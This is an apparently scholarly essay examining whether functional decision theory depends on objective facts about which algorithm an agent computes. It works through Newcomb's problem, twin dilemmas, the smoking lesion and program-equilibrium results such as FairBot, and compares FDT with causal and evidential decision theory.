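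The repair causes a problem in Schwarz's Procreation case. With the payoffs used earlier, a miserable life with children is worth 10, and the son's default, a childless life, is worth 100. Under the original step 4, he compares 10 with 100 and remains childless, as Schwarz thinks he should. Under the repaired version, remaining childless is worth q × 5 + (1 − q) × 100, where q is the probability that his father's decision process matches his, so he should have children if q exceeds about 0.95. A son could seldom be that sure, but if he were, pragmatic FDT would recommend having children, which Schwarz finds absurd. Going back to the original step 4 would avoid this but make the theory's advice in Newcomb's problem unstable again.

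The repaired version also handles imperfect copies. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match one's action 90% of the time. In their game, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator nothing. Fiona can represent such an opponent by setting q to 0.8 and assuming an even chance of cooperation otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. A commenter in *i want to review fdt are my criticisms legitimate* similarly suggests treating imperfect correlation between algorithms' outputs as uncertainty about whether they are equivalent.

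### What changes with the decision?

Suppose instead that the predictor looks for a gene that is 99.9% correlated with taking both boxes. The only isomorphism that could help Fiona would pair her act with her gene. The proponent of pragmatic FDT says nobody could validate this pairing without seeing the gene change with her decision. Fiona therefore takes both boxes and hopes she has the right gene. For the same reason, she smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

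This requirement looks too strict. The simulator makes its prediction before she chooses, so nobody sees that prediction change with her decision either. If an isomorphism had to meet the requirement, the simulator would fail along with the gene, and pragmatic FDT would give the same advice as CDT.

A fairer test changes the chooser's situation, like the test that separated the simulation from the rock. Suppose that before the predictor makes any predictions, researchers recruit 1,000 people and toss a coin for each to decide whether box A will hold $1,000 or $2,000,000. Nearly everyone in the $2,000,000 group will take both boxes, and a simulator will predict this. A predictor who reads genes will make about the same predictions for both groups, because a coin toss can't alter anyone's genes. The proponent recommends such randomized trials for checking predictors who claim a good record,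 because the trials expose those who rely on a superficial correlation.

Pragmatic FDT therefore uses a different causal test from CDT's. The trial measures how the situation affects the prediction, whereas a CDT agent wants to know how her act affects it, so she can accept the trial's results and still take both boxes. Fiona must also suppose that the prediction would differ if her function returned a different act in the same situation. No trial can confirm this counterpossible, and she supposes it only because step 3 requires her to.

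jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that there are no facts about what would be the case if a program returned an output that it does not return, and that FDT is ill-defined because it needs them. The argument is about Yudkowsky and Soares's equation (4), but it seems to apply to step 3 as well. The proponent of pragmatic FDT accepts that an agent who pushed such a supposition far enough would reach a contradiction, and keeps her within fixed rules of reasoning so that she stops before she gets there. This is a practical safeguard, and the proponent admits that it can fail. A predictor could reward the agent for choosing whichever act her rules rank second, for example. That weakness concerns counterpossibles, though, and the trial still gives an objective reason to treat the simulator differently from the gene.

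The proponent also has an answer to MacAskill's complaint that FDT's advice changes abruptly as predictors become more sophisticated. The advice changes where a usable isomorphism appears, and it can change more than once. Fiona takes both boxes against someone who predicts from nationality alone. She usually does the same against a shrewd judge of character, whose instincts are too crude to respond to the details of her policy. She takes one box against a simulator. But if she can tell whether she is inside the simulation, she does best by taking one box there and both boxes outside it. The real and simulated situations then count as different inputs for her, and the simple pairing of her act with the printed label no longer holds.

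### Checking an isomorphism

Whether two processes compute the same function is easiest to check when one is an exact copy or faithful simulation of the other. Machines that run identical code are the next easiest, and they compute the same function unless a hardware fault, a timing problem or a number too big for the memory interferes. Different programs for the same task, such as two sorting methods, may also give the same outputs for the same inputs. Sometimes it is enough for a small part of the behaviour to match, as with thermostats from rival firms that both turn on the heating when a room gets too cold. If nobody can see inside a process, the remaining method is to test it on many different inputs and search hard for one where its output differs from the other's.

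Testing a machine from outside doesn't require assuming that it runs a particular program, an assumption that MacAskill's interpretation claim puts in doubt. The tests compare what hands, screens and levers do when someone changes the situation, so they also exclude the rock. An engineer's confidence that a chip runs a program ultimately rests on tests like these.

Such tests also give q a clear meaning. If Nadia differed from Fiona in one game out of 100, the chance that 300 randomly chosen games would reveal no difference is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 matches give Fiona good evidence that they differ in fewer than one game out of 100. But somebody has to decide which games to draw from. Fiona wants to know about one particular game, and she can only test others that resemble it. Whether they resemble it closely enough is a matter of judgement, just as engineers who test a bridge with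 lorries have to judge whether the results apply to buses.

### When isomorphisms disagree

In step 4, Fiona acts on the best single isomorphism, which can lead her to the worse choice when several hold at once. Suppose that three predictors have each simulated her choice between going left and going right. The first has paid her $1,000,000 if it predicted left. The other two have each paid her $700,000 if they predicted right. If she considers one isomorphism at a time and gives the remaining predictions even odds, going left seems worth $1,700,000 and going right $1,550,000. But all three simulations are accurate, so she gets $1,000,000 if she goes left and $1,400,000 if she goes right. She should combine the isomorphisms into one that pairs her choice with all three predictions.

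Other isomorphisms correspond to competing claims about how Nadia behaves, which Fiona can weigh as she would any others. For example, Fiona might think it 60% likely that Nadia acts as she does and 40% likely that Nadia does the opposite. With the twin payoffs, cooperating is then worth $600,000 and defecting $401,000, so Fiona cooperates.

The three-range circuits are harder because both descriptions of them are accurate. Fiona can't rely on the rule that both women cooperate or both defect, since it fails for medium voltages. But the isomorphism between the voltages holds, so in this case the decision problem determines which description is right, provided that Fiona can aim for a high voltage and not just for cooperating.

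Pragmatic FDT includes a condition of this kind. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if she can see that he means to pay her later. Looking trustworthy would be enough, but the traveller may not be able to do that at will. He may, however, be able to make himself willing to pay by dwelling on how grateful he will be. He should use an isomorphism whose outputs he can produce.

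When policies tie, a trivial detail such as a serial number can matter. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) imagines 1,000 agents who decide in the same way but have different serial numbers. If at least one pays $1 to volunteer, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000. On the version of FDT that chooses policies, having only agent 1 volunteer is exactly as good as having any other single agent volunteer. Each of these policies is worth about $999,000 to an agent who doesn't yet know her number. As loops points out, Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for breaking such ties.

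If all the agents break the tie in the same way, one of them volunteers. If each has her own unrelated habit, each in effect picks one of the 1,000 agents at random and volunteers only if she picked herself. The chance that nobody volunteers is then 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In most games it would be reasonable to ignore how an agent breaks ties when asking whether others share her function, but here the outcome depends almost entirely on it. We can tell from the payoffs that this detail matters, but not which agents share it.

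### Is it wishful to choose by payoff?

A search that favours profitable isomorphisms doesn't, in principle, let Fiona believe whatever would benefit her most, because a larger prize doesn't make an isomorphism more likely to hold. The procedure also handles MacAskill's example of the US economy well. To use an isomorphism with the economy, Fiona would have to know which economic events correspond to her inputs and outputs, and how those events would affect her. Nobody has proposed a plausible isomorphism of that kind.

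The risk is greater when the search is long. Suppose Fiona examines 1,000 candidates, none of which holds, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly passing her checks. The chance that at least one passes is about 63%, and if several do, she will act on the most profitable. She can protect herself by testing her chosen candidate again on new cases, as Sutter and colleagues did with their mappings.

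She could also be wishful about which inputs φ covers. If it covers few enough, almost anyone will match her. Suppose a man cooperates when the payoffs are printed on white paper and defects when they are printed on yellow. If every game in which Fiona defects were on yellow paper, he would pass all her tests, and she might cooperate with him in a game on white paper where he would have cooperated anyway. One more test, with the colours swapped, would reveal the difference. Fiona can think of this test because she knows that her own choice doesn't depend on the colour of the paper. So she needs some idea of what her decision responds to before she can compare it with anyone else's, and she can't get that from the payoffs alone.

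The proponent concedes that finding isomorphisms can be arbitrarily difficult, that an agent will often find none, and that agents with different abilities will legitimately make different choices. An agent who assumed she could always find an isomorphism if one existed might fall into contradiction. The advice therefore depends on what an agent can discover, which is less troubling than there being no fact to discover.

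Even if Fiona finds no isomorphism and defaults to CDT, she still needs a description that groups physical states together. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT treats an agent's act as a single variable, although a detailed enough model of the agent would contain only transistors or neurons. A model with one variable for the act may leave out side effects, as when a machine overheats because one choice takes more computation than another.

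### Games whose players are programs

In some games, the rules supply the right description. Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma with the twin payoffs submit it, each gets $1,000,000. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most $1,000, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

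This program compares agents at the finest level of description, the program text, so a single extra space would make it defect. It would also defect against a version of itself written in "c", a language that differs from C only in swapping upper and lower case.

Barasz and colleagues (2014) removed the need for identical text. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, from the axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots written differently by different people will cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let M be the statement that both cooperate. Arithmetic can prove that if M has a proof, then M is true, because each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate itself. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, arithmetic can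 then prove M itself. Both programs therefore find the proof they need and cooperate. FairBot's search has no time limit, but Critch (2019) extended the approach to programs with limited resources.

There are several ways to build such a program. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a relative of FairBot that looks for a reason to cooperate and a reason to defect at the same time, and acts on the first one it can prove. Like FairBot, it cooperates with itself and defects against a program that always defects. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and with the twin payoffs this costs its owner $1,000. If arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement would have a proof. FairBot would then cooperate, while its relative's action would depend on the order in which it searched.

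Oesterheld (2019) used simulation instead of proof. With a small probability, say 1%, Oesterheld's program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but the chain ends after 100 programs on average. The last one cooperates, so all the others do too. Someone who submits a program that always defects can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 against this program, far less than the $1,000,000 from cooperating.

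These results show that agents can cooperate reliably without being identical and without any definition of "the same algorithm". FairBot checks only whether the other program will cooperate with it, not whether the two programs are similar. But the results don't favour FDT over CDT. Each program reads the other's text, so a player's choice of program causally affects how the other program responds. A CDT agent playing against FairBot would therefore submit a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate.

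The theories differ when an agent acts after someone has examined her. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares pictures a universe with a slot for the algorithm that a predictor predicts, and argues that an algorithm in that slot does better if it takes account of logical as well as causal connections. This picture works best if the algorithm is a text that someone can put into the slot. Such a text exists in Soares and Fallenstein's example of an artificial agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict its choice with 90% accuracy.

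Fiona's brain doesn't come with a program text, so somebody would have to write a program that describes her before FairBot could play against her. The writer would face all the earlier choices about grain and about how to group physical states. One writer might include the year she met Nadia, and another might leave it out. This difference need not matter to FairBot, because if both programs describe her choices correctly, a proof that one of them cooperates in this game shows that Fiona will cooperate, and the other program must cooperate too. FairBot may still treat the two programs differently in practice, because a proof that is short for one may be too long to find for the other.

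A proof cannot establish that either text is correct. In a program game, the rules guarantee that a player does what its text specifies, and a program that did anything else would count as a different player. But Fiona may depart from the text because she is tired, has misheard the payoffs, or changes her mind before reaching the button. A proof about the text would then not apply to her, and the only way to find out how often this happens is to watch what she does.

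## Does functional decision theory need an objective fact about algorithms?

So far, Fiona has looked for a fact or a test that would settle whether Nadia or the predictor computes her function. Some defenders of FDT think she doesn't need one, because the arrows in her graph are part of how she thinks about the problem. Others reply that CDT has the same problem, or that anyone who thinks minds are computations has it. A defender might also keep most of FDT's advice but change what the agent supposes, so that she never has to ask who shares her function. The smoking lesion is a useful test of these replies. Yudkowsky and Soares want one theory that recommends both smoking and taking one box, so a reply that doesn't distinguish a lesion from a predictor loses much of their case against EDT.

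### A graph in the agent's head

Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations are. They explain in a footnote that they speak of two agents implementing the same function only to simplify the exposition, and that they could have said the agents depend on each other. They also treat the scenarios that Fiona imagines as tools she builds from her beliefs to compare her options, not as possible worlds that exist whether or not she thinks of them. The scenario in which her function returns "two boxes" can leave out most of the detail, and she can discard it after she has used it.

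But Yudkowsky and Soares still need some graphs to be right and others wrong. They require Fiona to imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on her function's output. They also assess agents only in situations that the agents' models describe accurately, because someone who thinks she is playing draughts when she is playing chess may lose for reasons unrelated to her decision theory. A shopkeeper can add up a bill without deciding whether numbers exist, but she assumes that the bill has a correct total. Fiona similarly assumes that there is a correct graph, and MacAskill objects that no fact determines which graph is correct.

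Demski replies that dependence might be subjective, as probability is for Bayesians, who treat it as a degree of belief. Many Bayesians accept that two reasonable people can start with different probabilities, so they should be less shocked if two reasonable people draw different graphs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that anyone inventing probability theory would have gone astray by worrying too much about which beliefs are objectively correct. It was more useful to treat that question as entirely subjective and work out what coherence requires, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. The essay suggests that people have made a similar mistake with counterfactuals by searching too hard for a correct procedure.

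Demski concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse, and that already having a lot of it is no reason to accept more. The two kinds of indeterminacy also differ in whether more evidence can bring people to agree. Suppose two people disagree about whether a coin is fair or lands heads 90% of the time. One thinks the probability that it is biased is 1%, and the other thinks it is 99%. If the coin then lands heads 45 times in 50 tosses, both will be more than 99.99% sure that it is biased. Now suppose two observers know every physical fact about Fiona and Nadia, including how each would act in other situations. One draws an arrow to Nadia's act, and the other leaves it out because Nadia has forgotten a date. They have no more evidence to collect. Fiona cooperates under one graph and defects under the other, and a subjectivist has to say that neither graph is a mistake.

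### What would make a graph wrong?

A subjectivist still needs to exclude some graphs, because otherwise Fiona could draw an arrow to any rock. One idea from discussions on LessWrong is that an agent's suppositions should be consistent with her predictions. Suppose Fiona would be 99% sure that box B is full if she learned that she takes one box, and 1% sure if she learned that she takes both. A graph without an arrow to the predictor's prediction gives the same probability in both cases, so it conflicts with at least one of her estimates. The constraint therefore excludes that graph, as FDT requires.

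The constraint gives the wrong result in the smoking lesion problem, where it turns FDT into EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. They don't say how common the lesion is, so suppose that half of all people smoke, and that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. A smoker then avoids cancer with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206, and a non-smoker with probability 0.794. If Fiona's predictions about herself match these figures, the constraint requires her to draw an arrow from her function's output to the cancer. Smoking then has an expected value of $207,000 and refraining $794,000, so she refrains.

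We could judge graphs by their results instead. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek doubts that one graph or ordering of possibilities suits every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones earn them the most across a range of typical problems. But a choice can be correlated with good results without causing them. In our example, non-smokers do better than smokers by $587,000 on average, just as people who take one box do better than people who take both. An agent who learned only from records of others' choices and payoffs would copy the non-smokers.

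Yudkowsky and Soares have a better test, in which a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. One is to take one box, and it takes effect before the predictor predicts her choice. The other is not to smoke, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first because it makes the predictor much more likely to fill box B. She refuses the second because it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without improving her health. This test distinguishes the predictor from the lesion by ordinary causation, so nobody has to decide what the predictor computes.

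The same test fails for twins. If Fiona binds herself to cooperate, that doesn't affect what her twin in the next room does, so a CDT agent would refuse to make the commitment. Someone who thinks Fiona should cooperate with her twin needs an arrow that this kind of commitment can't justify.

### What counts as one agent?

A post on LessWrong argues that comparing payoffs can't settle whether that arrow belongs in the graph, because FDT and CDT start from different views of what an agent is. CDT treats the agent as a particular physical thing, while FDT treats her as an algorithm, so that anyone who runs the same algorithm counts as the same agent for the purposes of the decision. According to the post, FDT recommends cooperating in the twin dilemma only for this reason, and the two theories are not really solving the same problem. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*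 quotes a similar opinion, that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT".

The post invents a "genetic decision theory", which treats everyone with the same genes as one agent, to show that good payoffs prove little. Identical twins who follow it both cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000. Nobody would conclude from this payoff that an agent is a set of genes. The post compares FDT and CDT to two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure and pain matter but disagree about which beings are conscious. Their advice will often differ, but we learn nothing about ethics from the difference.

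Commenters replied that the genetic theory is mistaken, because identical twins sometimes make different choices. If one twin follows the genetic theory and the other follows CDT, the first cooperates and gets nothing, while the second defects and gets $1,001,000. The post's author agreed and said this supports the argument. The author's reasoning was that the genetic theory fails because it predicts the other twin's act badly, so people should compare the accuracy of views of agency before they compare the payoffs of decision theories. Another commenter proposed a simulated tournament in which agents repeatedly face predictors and similar problems. The author replied that the winner would depend on how often each problem came up. For example, a tournament with many cases of Schwarz's Procreation would favour CDT.

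Accuracy rules out the genetic theory, but it doesn't favor either FDT or CDT in the original twin dilemma. A CDT agent can be just as sure as Fiona that her twin will act as she does. The CDT agent only denies that this gives her a reason to cooperate. Accuracy alone also can't settle what Fiona should do about Nadia, since the description that includes the forgotten date and the one that omits it are both true.

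### CDT also takes its graph as given

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* calls FDT more "a promissory note" than a new decision theory, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to determine what depends on what. Demski answers that CDT is a promissory note too. A CDT agent starts with a causal graph, but CDT doesn't specify how to draw it, just as equation (4) doesn't specify how Fiona should draw hers.

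But researchers have methods for checking whether a causal graph is right. Suppose they toss a coin to decide who smokes. About half the people in each group will have the lesion, so about 50% of each group will avoid cancer. Among people who chose for themselves, the figures were 20.6% for smokers and 79.4% for non-smokers. The trial would show that smoking doesn't cause the cancer, so a graph with an arrow from smoking to cancer is wrong. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, observes that ordinary counterfactuals seem "reasonably objective", since we can be wrong about them and can have evidence about them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a comparable method for dependence on a function, as does Kocurek. *Operationalizing FDT* sets out to define a "logical do-operator" for Parfit's hitchhiker, but it applies the operator to a graph that its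 author has already drawn.

Demski doubts that causal structure is so much easier to discover. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself would see the simulation make the same move every time. The robot might well find it easier to infer that it directly controls the simulation than to work out that the two run on separate computers and don't causally influence each other.

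The example is stronger if the robot runs an experiment, choosing its acts with a built-in random number generator. The simulation contains the same generator with the same starting number, so their acts match in every round, and the robot seems to control the simulation. If each uses a separate coin instead, their acts match only about half the time, and the robot no longer seems to have control. The experiment therefore supports FDT's graph when the robot uses the generator and CDT's when it uses a coin. A defender of CDT can reply that a proper trial needs a source of chance that is independent of everything else in the experiment, which the generator is not. Demski doesn't claim that the result with the generator would vindicate FDT either, since causal methods that pick up logical connections would do so by an "unprincipled accident". The worry about FDT is that there may be no principled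 way to pick them up.

Demski also argued that CDT will eventually need logical counterfactuals, because physics is mathematics, so supposing a different physical event means supposing different mathematics. A commenter replied that physicists can describe the world as a system that moves from state to state and ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed. That change would break a physical law, but the question has a definite answer. Demski accepted this and gave up the argument.

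A defender of CDT also has to say which suppositions matter for choice, and no experiment can settle that. Schwarz, who defends CDT, grants that when a predictor is very reliable, "if you took one box, you would get a million" is true on one reading, in which we imagine that the predictor would have foreseen the choice. Schwarz thinks the other reading, which holds the contents of the box fixed, is more natural, and CDT needs that one. Once the defender has settled on a reading, though, a trial can correct the graph. The comparison with CDT therefore answers the complaint that equation (4) takes its graph as an input, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's claim that Fiona has nothing to discover when she wonders which graph is right.

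### Minds and observers

Demski also replies that other people need facts about algorithms too. Someone who holds a computational theory of mind thinks that whether an animal is suffering depends on which computations its brain performs. If there are no facts about which computations a brain performs, there may be no facts about who is suffering. Demski also wants such facts for anthropic reasoning, in which an agent has to consider everywhere in the world that an observer like her might be. Even some arguments for one-boxing under CDT need them. Neal recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates the chooser, because the chooser might be the simulation, but this argument works only if something makes the simulation conscious.

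This is a good argument against a critic who accepts a computational theory of mind, but it doesn't show that the facts exist. Searle used the wall to argue against such theories, and he would take Demski's reply as one more reason to abandon them. It is also easier to abandon FDT than the view that there are facts about suffering. People do suffer, so if computation can't explain it, something else must. FDT has rivals that don't mention algorithms, and a critic can use one of them instead.

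Computational theories of mind and FDT also need different facts. To say that Fiona and Nadia are both conscious, a computational theorist needs each of them to run some program that is sufficient for consciousness, but not necessarily the same one. Nadia's forgotten date doesn't affect whether they are conscious, and neither does describing their brains more finely. FDT needs a fact about whether they share a function, and the answer can depend on both the date and how finely their brains are described. An account of computation that excludes rocks and walls might therefore be enough for a theory of mind but still leave Fiona unsure whether to cooperate.

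Anthropic reasoning is a closer parallel, since an agent who wonders which observer she is has to decide who counts as relevantly like her. This question is much the same as the one about Nadia. Finney's weights for computations, which came from anthropics, made Fiona's choice depend on a few bits in how someone wrote a program. If anthropic reasoning has the same difficulty, the problem isn't unique to FDT, but FDT's defenders haven't solved it yet.

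### A different kind of agent

Fiona could keep much of FDT's advice by supposing that she is the kind of agent who chooses act A in her present problem. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares make her suppose a mathematical falsehood instead. The supposition about what kind of agent she is may be false, but it isn't impossible, because some possible agents, who needn't follow FDT, do choose A.

Kocurek develops a similar idea by treating a decision algorithm as a rule that describes how someone is disposed to decide. "If Fiona's decision algorithm returned 'two boxes'" can then mean that the function she actually uses returned something else, which is impossible, or that she used a different function, which is possible. "If the winning number were even" is ambiguous in the same way when 7 has won a lottery, since 7 couldn't have been even but an even number could have won. Kocurek thinks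 the second reading suits most people, because they don't know exactly how they make decisions. The first better suits an artificial agent that can read its own source code, or a person so convinced of a decision theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended.

This helps with the indeterminacy objection because the predictor no longer has to compute Fiona's function. The predictor only needs to have had a reliable sign of Fiona's disposition when she made her prediction. That disposition caused the prediction and will also cause Fiona's act. If Fiona had been disposed to take both boxes, the predictor would probably have noticed and left box B empty. So a disposition to take one box is worth $990,000 in expectation, compared with $11,000 for a disposition to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares object to imagining a different function because the predictor would still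 have predicted the original. Their objection doesn't apply here, because Fiona supposes that she already had the other disposition when the predictor examined her.

The reading also gets the smoking lesion right. The lesion, present since birth, helps cause a disposition to smoke, but the disposition doesn't cause the lesion. So if Fiona supposes she is disposed differently, her chance of avoiding cancer stays the same, and smoking is better by $1,000. Kocurek adds that she should still stay in Damascus when Death is coming for her.

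The twin dilemma, which Kocurek doesn't discuss, is a problem for this reading. Fiona's disposition didn't cause her twin's. If she had been disposed to defect, then by ordinary standards her twin would have been no different, and Fiona would have gained $1,000. We could avoid this by reasoning back to whatever made the twins alike, such as their shared upbringing, and supposing that it had been different for both. But the lesion in Fiona's past also helped to shape her disposition. If she may reason back to her upbringing, it is hard to see why she may not also reason back to the lesion, conclude that a woman who refrains would probably not have had it, and stop smoking. FDT avoids this problem by drawing an arrow from a shared function to the twin but not to the lesion, which requires a fact about what the twin computes.

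Schwarz's supposition has the same strength and the same weakness. In Procreation, the son can suppose that he is the kind of man who stays childless without supposing anything about his father, so he stays childless and enjoys his life. This is a better result for him, but the same reasoning leads Fiona to defect against her twin.

### Correlation or concern

EDT avoids questions about algorithms because it uses only conditional probabilities. With the twin payoffs, it recommends that Fiona cooperate with Nadia if Nadia is more than 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate if Fiona does than if she doesn't. The forgotten date matters only if it weakens this correlation, and someone could in principle measure the correlation by watching pairs of old friends. EDT also recommends taking one box if the predictor is accurate enough, whether she runs a simulation or knows only that Scottish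 people tend to take one box.

The usual objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, an EDT agent refrains from smoking if her probability of having the lesion is more than about 0.1 percentage points higher given that she smokes than given that she refrains. Some defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence", which says that the agent can already feel whether she wants to smoke, so her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent who reasons this way smokes, but also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

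The LessWrong post about views of agency suggests a way to avoid that result. If an agent smokes because her decision theory recommends it, she is unlike the people in the statistics, who smoked because they loved smoking, so their cancer rates aren't evidence about whether she has the lesion. Her choice is still evidence about a predictor who examined how she decides, so she can take one box. If this is right, EDT gives the same answers as FDT in both problems, and the smoking lesion is no reason to prefer FDT. But the agent then has to judge which people are relevantly like her, and EDT's advice depends heavily on what she believes about herself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent who is already certain she will take both boxes can't calculate the value of taking one, because she gives that act a probability of zero.

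Schwarz would change what agents want instead of how they choose. Suppose Fiona follows CDT but cares about her twin's money as much as her own. If her twin cooperates, their combined payoff is $2,000,000 when Fiona cooperates and $1,001,000 when she defects. If her twin defects, the totals are $1,001,000 and $2,000. Fiona therefore cooperates whatever her twin does, and she doesn't need to know how her twin thinks. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't trouble Schwarz, who thinks such situations practically never arise.

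| What the agent considers | Newcomb's problem with a simulator | Twin dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if my function returned this act? (FDT) | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |
| What if I were disposed to choose this act? (Schwarz, Kocurek) | One box | Defect, unless her disposition helped to cause her twin's | Smoke |
| What would I expect if I learned that I chose this act? (EDT) | One box | Cooperate | Refrain, on the standard formulation |
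| What would this act cause, for me and my twin? (CDT with concern for the twin) | Both boxes | Cooperate | Smoke |

Only the top row needs a fact about shared functions. It is also the only row that gives all three answers Yudkowsky and Soares want, unless the LessWrong post's argument about smoking succeeds. Even if it does, EDT and FDT disagree about Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the traveller is safely in town, an EDT agent sees paying the driver as news that she is $1,000 poorer, so she refuses. A driver who can foresee this leaves her in the desert. The post treats this disagreement as a separate matter. FDT recommends paying because it assesses a choice from the agent's position before she knew she would be rescued, and an EDT agent could do the same without deciding which function anyone computes.
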